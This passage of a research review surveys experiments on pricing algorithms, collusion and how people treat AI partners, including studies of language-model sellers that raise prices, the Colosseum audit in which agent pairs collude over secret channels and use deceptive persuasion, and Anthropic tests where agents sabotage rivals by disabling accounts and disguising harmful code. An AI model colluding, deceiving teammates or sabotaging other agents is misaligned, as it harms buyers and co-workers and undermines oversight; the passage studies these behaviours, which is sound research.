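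Some platforms send price recommendations to all their sellers. In a US case about New Jersey hotels that used the same pricing software, the hotels argued that its recommendations were not binding. The authorities replied that even non-binding recommendations can help firms collude. Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, tested whether such recommendations can do this, with 162 participants in markets with three sellers and 30 buyers. Prices ran from the competitive price of 1 to the monopoly price of 10. A third of the participants received no recommendations. The others received them every round from one of two algorithms, without asking for them. They knew that all sellers in their market saw the same number and that the algorithm was meant to raise joint profits, but not how it worked.

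Both algorithms start by recommending 10 and differ in what they do when a seller charges less. The harsh one recommends 1 for three rounds and then returns to 10. Three rounds is the shortest punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. A seller who charges 9 while the others charge 10 earns 270 instead of 100, a gain of 170. Each round at a price of 1 costs this seller 90. Because each further round has a 95% chance of taking place, the expected cost is about 167 for two rounds of punishment and about 244 for three.

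The soft algorithm recommends the lowest price from the previous round, and returns to 10 once all three sellers have charged the same price. Hunold and Werner designed it this way because people in earlier experiments rarely punished harshly. But the punishment is much smaller than the gain from undercutting. A seller who charges 9 while the others charge 10 gains 170 in that round. The algorithm then recommends 9, and if everyone follows it, the undercutter earns 90 instead of 100 in the next round.

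The table shows average prices for the six matching groups in each condition.

| | No recommendations | Harsh algorithm | Soft algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 2.62 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| Median | 4.42 | 4.71 | 2.77 |
| Highest group | 4.94 | 7.96 | 3.50 |

The soft algorithm lowered prices (p < 0.05). In the first round, at least one seller ignored the recommended price of 10 in 86% of all markets that received recommendations. The soft algorithm's second recommendation averaged 5.33, which was high enough for sellers to undercut again, and prices kept falling. The first punishment lasted 5.4 rounds on average, longer than the harsh algorithm's three. Many markets then settled at a price of 1, where sellers continued to ignore the algorithm's recommendation of 10, which it repeated because all the prices were equal.

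The harsh algorithm had no detectable effect on the average price (p = 0.82), but prices varied much more between groups. One group averaged 7.96, far above any group without recommendations, and another averaged 1.45. A tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect. But each condition had only six groups, so a single unusual group strongly affects the spread.

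Hunold and Werner looked for an explanation in a questionnaire about people's willingness to punish unfair behaviour. Recommendations lowered prices in markets where sellers were reluctant to punish. Hunold and Werner warn that a provider who knew its sellers well could aim collusive recommendations at those most likely to respond. But neither algorithm raised prices significantly even among the sellers most willing to punish, so the data offer little support for that worry. Participants filled in the questionnaire after playing, so their experience in the market may have affected their answers.

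### Designing the rule in advance

Many online sellers use repricing software, setting simple rules such as "match the cheapest rival" and leaving them to run. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) studies how the design of this software affects prices. It analyses data from 966 people in 483 pairs, recruited through Prolific.

Each participant set up a rule on a dashboard modelled on commercial software. They chose a starting price, what to do after making a sale and what to do after losing one to the rival. The dashboard allowed 67,068 different rules. The two sellers' rules then competed for 50 rounds, taking turns to change price. One buyer per round bought from the cheaper seller, or from a random one if the prices were equal. Prices ran from 2, the competitive price, to 10, the monopoly price. Participants played five of these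 50-round supergames, all with the same rival. They could not intervene during a supergame, but they saw the results and could change their rule before the next one.

Hillenbrand and colleagues compared a plain dashboard with five versions that added features common in commercial software. One feature was a warning that undercutting could start a race to the bottom, with suggestions for avoiding it, such as starting with a high price. Some sellers could also consult a language model, either a neutral one or one instructed to promote cooperative strategies. Others saw a menu with three ready-made rules. In the last version, sellers read on the dashboard that both would earn more if they used tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10, and they could fill in this rule with a single click.

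| Added to the dashboard | Pairs | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88 | 3.43 | 0.18 |
| Neutral language-model advice | 71 | 3.52 | 0.19 |
| Warning about price wars | 82 | 4.13 | 0.27 |
| Warning and language-model advice to cooperate | 78 | 4.15 | 0.27 |
| Warning and menu of three rules | 82 | 4.26 | 0.28 |
| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat | 82 | 5.28 | 0.41 |

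Every version with a warning raised prices significantly compared with the plain dashboard (p < 0.01). The version with one-click tit-for-tat raised them most, although only 40% of its rules were tit-for-tat, compared with 8% on the plain dashboard. Sellers who were given a warning started with higher prices and chose rules that undercut less.

Neutral language-model advice had no significant effect, and advice to cooperate added nothing to the warning. These results may reflect the adviser used more than language models in general. It ran on Llama 3.3, a Meta model from December 2024, and participants were free to ignore it. By the last supergame, only 25% of sellers consulted the neutral adviser and 19% consulted the one that recommended cooperation.

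Because every strategy was written down, Hillenbrand and colleagues could also replay the rules from the first supergame against new rivals. Rules written with one-click tit-for-tat available raised the price by 0.63 even when the rival had used the plain dashboard, and the warning alone raised it by 0.33. Both effects are smaller than in the original pairs, where both sellers had seen the same message. Such replays can extend a test with participants to every pairing without further recruitment, but they can't show how people would have changed their rules after facing a different rival.

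The results are relevant to the regulation of pricing software. The US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage's rent-setting software had a feature that passed on price increases in full but dampened decreases. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would require the feature to treat increases and decreases alike. Hillenbrand and colleagues consider this standard too narrow, because a warning or a ready-made rule can raise prices even without this difference in treatment.

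### Rules written by language models

In an extension, Hillenbrand and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, gave them the plain dashboard and told them to maximise their own profit. They tested Llama 3.3 and two models released in February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. They ran the two newer models with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

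Pairs of Llama models charged less than people using the same dashboard. The newer models charged more, and GLM-5 with reasoning had the highest average price of any condition, human or model. Most of the models ended up with high starting prices and rules similar to tit-for-tat, though no one had suggested this.

Many of these pairs matched a model with a copy of itself, so Hillenbrand and colleagues also ran 75 pairs that covered every combination of the five setups. The average price was 3.55, not significantly different from the human average of 3.43. In the 15 pairs where both models used reasoning, it was 5.20, about the same as for people with one-click tit-for-tat. Ten of those 15 pairs still matched a model with itself, so only five can be used to check whether prices stay high when the two models differ.

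The extension, an agents-only run, suggests that letting a capable language model choose the pricing rule could raise prices more than warning human sellers does, but only if the rival also lets a model choose. Replaying the models' rules against the rules people wrote on the plain dashboard would show what happens when only one seller lets a model choose.

### When human control weakens collusion and when advice strengthens it

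Human control weakened collusion most clearly when people could change individual prices during play. The best evidence comes from Normann and colleagues' experiment, in the markets where both sellers used the algorithm. The average price was 4.0 when sellers could not override it and 2.3 when they could. Collusion requires both sellers to stick to the plan in every round, and one override is enough to start a price war. The comparison is imperfect because sellers chose whether to use the algorithm, and those willing to give up control may be more cooperative than those who only wanted advice.

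The advice that did raise prices reached people before play began, when they were choosing a rule they could not change for 50 rounds. A seller whom the dashboard persuaded to cooperate therefore could not stop cooperating in round 2. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that human control does not protect against this kind of influence, because the software provider influences prices through the people in control. Their results with language models suggest that removing people could make the problem worse.

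Commitment is probably only part of the explanation. The dashboard showed both sellers which rule to use and why, while Hunold and Werner's participants had to work out the algorithm's rule from its recommendations. Hillenbrand and colleagues' sellers faced the same rival in all five supergames, which gave them more reason to build trust. Hunold and Werner's markets had a third seller, which makes collusion harder. Werner co-authored all three experiments, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

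Repeating the one-click condition with a button that lets sellers change their price during the 50 rounds would isolate the effect of commitment. If prices fell back towards 3.43, that would mean the ability to intervene protects buyers. Until someone runs that test, testers should give participants the same defaults, messages and control that users will have in deployment, including how often they can intervene.

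## How people's beliefs about their partners change the result

Before a mixed test starts, the tester has to decide what to tell participants about the agents. In Normann and Sternberg's study, sellers chose the high price less often when they knew about the tit-for-tat agent, even though it followed the same rule either way.

What people believe about a partner can affect what they expect it to do and how much they mind harming it. If the agent adapts during play, it reacts to the resulting changes in their behaviour, so a label shown only to people can also change what the agent does. An agents-only run with agents like Werner's can't show these effects, because those agents react to prices and have no information about who set them.

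### A group in which the label made little difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one programmed player into each group for ten rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each player receives 100 tokens and decides how many to pay into a shared account. The total is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally between the four players, so someone who contributes c tokens earns

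payoff = 100 − c + (1.5 / 4) × total contributions

Each token contributed returns only 0.375 to the contributor, but also 0.375 to each of the other three players. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 150, compared with 100 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 212.5.

The fourth player was always a program, but half the groups saw it labelled as a human and half as an AI. It followed one of three strategies: contribute everything, contribute nothing, or match the group's average from the previous round. Participants did not know the strategy. After each round they saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what any other player had contributed.

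The final sample had 236 people recruited through Prolific, 122 of them in groups with the AI label. Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, and the averages under the two labels differed by only a few tokens. In the main regression, a person contributed 0.28 tokens more for each extra token they had contributed in the previous round, and 0.14 more for each extra token the other three players contributed on average. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95.

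Mutzner and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction, that people would cooperate less with an AI in the group. In a test they had not registered, they found that the label's effect was smaller than 5 tokens in either direction. The analysis treats the members of a group as independent, and there were only about 80 groups. The conclusion still holds if the correlation within groups is below about 0.4, according to the design-effect formula given earlier.

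A bigger problem is that the regression compares people whose groups had contributed the same amount in the previous round. If the AI label had lowered contributions in round 1 and they had stayed low, the regression would have attributed part of the later drop to the earlier contributions rather than to the label. The 5-token limit therefore applies only to the label's effect within a round. The total effect over the game could be somewhat larger, though the similar averages suggest not much larger.

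The program's strategy made no significant difference either. For each person, playing with a program that gives all 100 tokens instead of none raises the average contribution of the other three players by about 33 tokens. According to the regression, that would change the person's next contribution by only about 5 tokens. Since people hardly respond to whether the fourth player gives everything or nothing, the experiment is not a very sensitive test of how they respond to that player's label.

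After the ten rounds, each participant played a prisoner's dilemma once with "another member" of their group. The partner's reply was simulated and always cooperative. About half of the participants cooperated after playing in groups with the human label. Cooperation was highest, at about two thirds, in groups where an AI-labelled program had matched the average, but the label had no significant effect overall. Participants in the AI groups could have assumed they were playing one of the two other people, so this result is weak evidence of how they would treat an AI partner.

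Mutzner and colleagues conclude that people responded to the group's behaviour rather than to the label, but they limit this claim to groups that receive anonymous feedback about the total. They warn that people may react differently when they can see what the AI contributes. Their program also made up only a quarter of the group, followed a fixed script and could not communicate, and the players had no shared history.

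### Partners in a pair

In two-player games, people have cooperated less with partners they believed to be machines. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played with another person and half with a bot running S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers gave some participants in each half correct information about their partner and gave the others false information.

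People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time while cooperation with bots held steady. But whether their partner was actually a bot or a human, people cooperated about ten percentage points less if they believed it was a bot, which was enough to cancel the bot's advantage. In another condition, 190 people learned that their partner was a bot and read that people do better if they treat it like a human. They behaved much like those who had not received this advice.

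The label had no significant effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even among people whose partners had made the same moves so far. These early comparisons separate people's reaction to the label from the bot's reaction to people.

People's beliefs also affected the bot's behaviour. S++ keeps a target payoff, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and falls when its actual payoffs are below the target. As the target falls, the bot becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell during games with people, and it fell furthest when they knew they were playing a bot. It stayed much higher in 50 simulated games between bots. An agents-only run would therefore have overstated how likely the bot is to try for mutual cooperation with people, especially those who know it is a bot.

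In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested two explanations for why people cooperate less with machines. People may expect machines to be selfish, or they may expect machines to cooperate but be more willing to take advantage of them. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers had participants play each game only once and predict their partner's choice. The AI's choices imitated those of human players.

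The clearest result comes from a trust game with 403 participants. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either cooperates, which gives both 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Among second players who had been trusted, 75% cooperated with a human but only 34% with an AI, although they had expected about as much trust from the AI (83%) as from a human (79%).

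The table shows cooperation rates in all four games. In Chicken, each player gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but both get nothing if both defect. In Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns most by cooperating too.

| Game | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
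| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

People cooperated less with an AI than with a human only in games where defecting against a cooperative partner earned them more. In Stag Hunt, such a defector earns 50 instead of 100 but beats the partner, who gets nothing. Cooperation with AI and human partners did not differ significantly in that game, so a wish to outperform machines is unlikely to explain the other results. In Werner's market, undercutting the agent also cost a seller money but left the agent with less, so the AI label alone probably does not explain why some people undercut it.

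The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker than that from the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and found p = 0.028 and p = 0.025. With two-tailed tests, both results would fall just short of significance. The trust result would be significant with either test, but *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people in some cultures do not exploit machines.

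### Expecting a machine that is not there

A belief can change a market even if no agent takes part. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, studied a laboratory market in which traders often push an asset's price far above its value before the price crashes. In the design described in the 2015 working paper, six traders buy and sell an asset that pays an average dividend of 24 in each of 15 rounds and is worthless afterwards, so it is worth 15 × 24 = 360 at the start and 24 less after each round. The traders had a printed table of these values.

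The experiment had 216 participants, all men and mostly students, in three conditions with 12 markets each. In condition A, all traders were human and knew it. In condition B, all traders were also human, but they knew only that they were in either B or condition C, where an algorithm also traded. Any difference between A and B must therefore come from the traders' beliefs. Before trading, everyone saw a word cloud of how earlier participants had expected an algorithm to trade, so that people in all conditions would have a similar idea of what one would do.

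Prices stayed closer to the asset's value when traders thought an algorithm might be present. Farjam and Kirchkamp estimate odds of 20,000 to 1 that this expectation reduced bubbles. The odds are probably too high, because the statistical model includes differences between groups in overall price level but not in bubble size. The comparison uses only 24 markets, so a few unusual groups could affect the result more than the model accounts for.

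Farjam and Kirchkamp can only speculate about the cause. People may find trading with computers less exciting, and other experiments have linked excitement to larger bubbles. Or they may expect an algorithm to be more rational, so they have less hope of selling an overpriced asset to someone else. The second explanation fits an experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014), in which bubbles were smaller when traders knew that the others had also had to answer questions about how the market works. Because that experiment involved no machines, part of the apparent reaction to machines may be a reaction to competent rivals.

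Other asset-market experiments have produced different results. In *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Grossklags and Schmidt in which an algorithm profited from inconsistent prices. Prices approached the correct values more slowly with a hidden algorithm than with no algorithm, but faster with an announced algorithm than with a hidden one. A test of only the hidden algorithm would have suggested that it harms the market whether or not traders know about it. But only the traders who heard about the algorithm received an explanation of algorithmic trading, and Farjam and Kirchkamp point out that this explanation may have changed their behaviour.

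Angerer and colleagues (2019), by contrast, found that telling traders an algorithm might be in the market, without describing its strategy, had no effect on prices. Bao and colleagues suggest that the wording and format of the announcement matter. A trader who doesn't know what the algorithm would do learns little from such an announcement, so testers should report the exact words that participants read.

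### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the four main experiments.

| | Mutzner and colleagues | Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Karpus and colleagues | Farjam and Kirchkamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 3 people, 1 program | 2 | 2 | 6 traders |
| Rounds | 10 | at least 50 | 1 | 15 per market |
| What people see of others' choices | group total | each move | first player's move in the trust game, otherwise nothing | anonymous trades |
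| Who loses from a selfish choice | all other members | the partner | the partner | depends on the trade |
| Effect of believing in a machine | none detected | less cooperation | less cooperation where exploiting it pays | smaller bubbles |

Mutzner and colleagues emphasise feedback in explaining their result. People who see only a total can't tell whether the machine's choices were generous or selfish, so they have little reason to treat it differently. This probably contributed to the result, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken games that Karpus and colleagues ran, participants chose without knowing their partner's choice, and they still appeared to cooperate less with an AI.

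Who is harmed may matter more. Someone who defects against a machine in a two-player game harms only the machine. In the public goods game, withholding a token reduces the payoff of each of the other three players by 0.375, and two thirds of that loss falls on people. A participant who didn't care about the AI would still have had a reason to contribute. This explanation fits an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), which Mutzner and colleagues discuss, where people did cooperate less in groups if they believed all their partners were machines.

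The two games had similar stakes, but in the trust game a single choice decided the whole amount. Taking 100 points instead of 70 in that game was worth 60 US cents. In the public goods game, a player who contributed nothing instead of everything gained 62.5 tokens per round, or about 42 pence over ten rounds.

People may exploit machines because they think nobody loses money. Karpus and colleagues report that participants felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI agents. Farjam and Kirchkamp ruled out this motive by telling traders that a passive participant would receive the algorithm's earnings, as Werner did in his market. Farjam and Kirchkamp's result therefore more likely reflects what traders expected an algorithm to do than a lack of concern for it. Because a participant received the earnings, both experiments could underestimate how harshly people would treat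 an agent whose profits go to a distant company. A tester could check this by running the same game twice, with the agent's earnings going to another participant in one version and to nobody in the other.

### Hiding the agent or disclosing it

If participants can't tell which players are agents, any difference between markets or teams with and without an agent comes from how the agent plays. But hiding the agent may require lying. Mutzner and colleagues told half of their participants that a program was a person and explained the deception afterwards. Many economics laboratories forbid this because people who expect to be deceived stop believing the instructions.

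Participants may also not believe a deception. In the public goods experiment, 44 of the 236 participants said afterwards that they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them did not make the label's effect significant, but it did make the estimate less precise. Deception is harder with agents that chat, since their writing style can reveal what they are.

Disclosure avoids deceiving participants and matches any deployment in which users know that they are dealing with an AI. But the result then reflects both the agent's strategy and people's reaction to the label, which may change as they get used to such agents. Disclosure is also unrealistic for many markets, because traders and online sellers often don't know whether a rival uses an algorithm. Farjam and Kirchkamp's condition B, in which people only suspect that an agent is present, is closer to these markets.

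The same conflict exists outside the laboratory. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether society should let bots hide what they are if this improves cooperation. Asking each person for permission would reveal the bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, but acknowledge that a screen also makes hiring fairer, whereas hiding a bot may be disrespectful to the people it deals with. Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of technology, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hopes for a "right to know" in most situations. If his view prevails, results with hidden agents will still help explain how an agent's strategy works, but they won't reliably predict its effect in use.

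### Measuring the label and the strategy separately

A tester who needs both answers can vary the partner and the label independently, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did. Suppose that such a test produced these cooperation rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 48% | 38% |
| Agent | 54% | 44% |

The machine label lowers cooperation by 10 points in both rows, and the agent's strategy raises it by 6 points in both columns. With truthful labels, the two effects combine to make cooperation 4 points lower with the agent than with a person (44% compared with 48%). A tester who used only truthful labels might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent's strategy is worse than a person's at encouraging cooperation.

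The label's effect can depend on whether the partner is actually a human or an agent. If the agent labelled as a machine had reached 50%, the label would have lowered the result by 10 points with a human partner but only 4 with the agent. This 6-point difference is called an interaction. With equal numbers in all four cells, its standard error is twice that of the average label effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many participants. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had less power to detect subtle interactions.

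Two of the four cells rely on false labels, which a tester can avoid by telling half of the participants the truth about their partner and telling the others only that it is equally likely to be a person or an agent. Assigning partners at random makes that statement true. Comparing human and agent partners among the uninformed participants isolates the effect of the partner's strategy. Comparing informed and uninformed participants who play with the agent gives the effect of disclosure. This effect will probably be smaller than if the uninformed participants had firmly believed that their partner was human, because they already suspect it may be an agent.

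Avoiding deception can also require extra participants. Farjam and Kirchkamp ran condition C, with 72 people, only so that they could truthfully tell traders in condition B that an algorithm might be in their market.

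## Language-model agents in groups and markets with people

The programs in the experiments on labels reacted only to moves, but a language-model agent can also read a description of its partner. If the rules allow conversation, the agent can make promises, threats and false claims. Several recent studies report that such agents collude, but nearly all of these studies had no human participants.

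### High prices among language-model sellers

Many of these studies build on an experiment by Fish and colleagues (2026), which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes and partly repeats. Two agents running GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, sold rival products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make, and buyers could choose not to buy. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round, but the agents couldn't message each other.

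Fish and colleagues told all the agents to maximise long-run profit, but used two versions of the instructions. The first added that agents should avoid undermining profitability, while the second encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. Neither version mentioned collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price.

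The repetition used DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, with 21 runs for each version. The wording still affected prices, but prices were lower. With the first version, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, 29% ended above the competitive price and none above the monopoly price.

Both sellers received the same instructions in every run. A human rival would not have read the sentence about protecting profits, so the wording could have less effect in a mixed market. When Hillenbrand and colleagues replayed people's pricing rules, a warning about price wars similarly raised prices less when only one seller had seen it. The runs also leave out sellers who undercut for the satisfaction of beating a rival, as some of Werner's participants may have done.

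### More sellers and unlike rivals

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers are less alike. They used the same kind of market and a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons before it answers. They told "patient" agents to value profit one round later at 95% of profit now, and "myopic" agents to ignore the future. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

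Two patient agents charged 1.80 on average, three charged 2.00, four charged 1.63 and five charged 1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare all these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and conclude that five sellers were only 3% above competition. But the competitive price itself falls as sellers enter. Under their demand formula, it is

competitive price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

where s is the share of all potential buyers who choose a given seller at that price. With two sellers, s is 0.47 and the price is 1.47. With five, s is 0.20 and the price is 1.31. The table uses the correct benchmark for each market.

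| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price. Collusion weakened with a fourth and fifth seller, but five sellers still charged about 15% more than the competitive price. This may be an underestimate, because it is based on the lowest of the five prices in the final round.

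The next table shows what happened in two-seller markets when a patient agent faced different rivals.

| Rival | Price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, also patient | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Smaller model (14 instead of 32 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| Myopic agent | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Agent that can't see past rival prices | 1.58 | 0.23 |
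| Frozen Q-learning agent | 1.51 | 0.07 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that a Q-learning rival disrupts collusion entirely, because prices never settled. But when the Q-learning agent kept learning, the price was about the same as with a rival that lacked price data, and they rate collusion in that case as medium. High prices hurt buyers even when they are unstable. Using the smaller model made little difference, perhaps because both models belong to the same family.

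The benefits of variety also depend on the model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. A myopic rival lowered the price to 2.00, and a rival without price data lowered it to 2.09, both still above the monopoly price. Each condition had only five runs, but the differences between conditions are large compared with the variation between runs.

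The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude helps. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, that instruction cut the price that two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude even when instructed not to. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that warnings were often not enough to prevent collusion in simulated markets.

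None of these markets included people, who can misread a price rise, lose patience or give up. Giving up would matter with the obedient GPT-5-mini agents, because a human seller can't earn much against a rival that charges 1.04. A firm that drove out its human competitors this way could later raise its price.

### Agents that plan to collude

Language-model agents can also collude inside a team. *Colosseum*, an audit by Nakamura and colleagues, gave two members of a team a secret channel and compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. The researchers sometimes told the pair to maximise its own joint reward and sometimes gave it no further instructions. They measured each agent's regret, which is how much it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The pair had an advantage if its members had less regret on average than the other agents. GPT-5.4 also rated the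 messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Models (out of 19) with | No further instructions | Told to maximise joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| A larger advantage for the pair | 11 | 15 |
| A collusion rating at least 1 point higher | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being asked. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this, because even if the channel had no effect, the pair's advantage would increase by chance in about half of the models. They also acknowledge that the secret channel gave the pair more chances to communicate, which could help even if the channel were public.

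Some of the agents described earlier planned to collude but often did not act on the plan. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that such plans can fail because the agents coordinate badly or because the harmful actions are not available. Without instructions to collude, the opposite pattern was more common, in which the pair gained an advantage but its messages looked innocent. Reading an agent's private reasoning may not reveal collusion either. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiments, researchers steered the agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not tell which from the meaning of the reasoning.

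*Colosseum* also tested persuasion in a task where agents divide up software jobs. The colluding agents presented poor choices as helpful advice, claimed to have authority or offered favours in return. At least one of these tactics helped them in almost every combination of model and communication network. But claims of authority and offers of favours sometimes backfired badly, because the colluders failed to coordinate with each other and all went for the same attractive job.

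All the targets of this persuasion were agents. A human colleague might ask why the same two team members always get the easy jobs, or check with a manager whether one of them really has authority. But people might be easier to persuade than agents, so it isn't clear whether a human team member would make collusion harder or easier.

### What agents-only runs can find

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several tests of the company's Claude models without human participants. In one, between three and eight agents competed on price. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels or the number of runs, so the test shows that the agents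 coordinated but not how much buyers would have lost.

Another test put agents into conflict by accident. Three copies of a model had to convert the same server program, each to a different target language, and initially had no information about each other. Anthropic ran the four-hour test 120 times per model. Copies of every model soon treated interference from the others as deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

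With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the others or the conflict did not end. Some Mythos-class agents made peace only after locking out their rivals, so the high share of truces does not mean they avoided sabotage.

This failure suits an agents-only run. The runs took 480 hours per model, and it would be hard to justify letting sabotage on this scale damage participants' work. A tester who saw no sabotage in 120 independent runs could also rule out a rate above 2.5%, but in most mixed tests that many runs would require far too many people.

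But the runs did not include the people who gave the conflicting instructions. In many runs that ended in a truce, the agents asked for a human to intervene. A supervisor could have ended the conflict within minutes by answering early, or made it worse by telling their agent to finish the job at any cost. A follow-up with three human supervisors would show how often each happens, and it could start from states saved just before the first sabotage.

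### Trials that include people

Some studies compare language-model agents with people who played the same game separately. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to repeat a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. In each of five rounds, 11 buyers and 11 sellers could each trade one unit by posting and accepting offers. Each knew only their own limit price. At the competitive price of $2.00, six trades would take place. The table shows the last round, with the agents' results averaged over ten runs.

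| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread around $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |

Smith's participants came much closer to the competitive price than the agents did. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by a cent at a time without ever closing the deal. Struski and colleagues point out that a high price among language-model agents is not clear evidence of collusion, because the agents may be bad at finding the competitive price. The simplest check is to run the market with myopic agents, which have no reason to collude. Keppo and colleagues did this, and their DeepSeek agents charged 1.47, exactly the competitive price.

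*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) makes a similar comparison for markets in which sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. The human data come from a 2011 experiment in which only 50% to 60% of sellers took part. In the agents' markets, participation was often close to 100%, but trade was concentrated on fewer sellers. Some agents kept trading even though they would have earned more by staying out. Real customers put pressure on sellers by leaving, so a test with agents as customers could miss an important limit on bad behaviour.

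People and agents do not interact in either study. A brief search found no laboratory markets in which paid participants compete with language-model sellers, so the experimental evidence on collusion between people and AI agents concerns simpler algorithms, such as Q-learning and tit-for-tat. The closest trial with language models is probably Yao and colleagues' trading game, in which each participant bargained with five GPT-4o agents. It measured earnings and completed trades but did not measure collusion.

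One obstacle is that the agents respond slowly. Keppo and colleagues' two-seller markets took about three minutes per round on their computers, or roughly 90 seconds per agent. At that pace, a participant playing Werner's 53 rounds against one agent would wait well over an hour in total. Faster commercial models would shorten the wait.

### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents did all the bargaining for real people trading real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Participants could not approve, reject or change a deal once bargaining had started.

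Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants later exchanged the goods in person. Participants learned which market was real and how the markets differed only after the survey.

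People with the stronger model got better results:

| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

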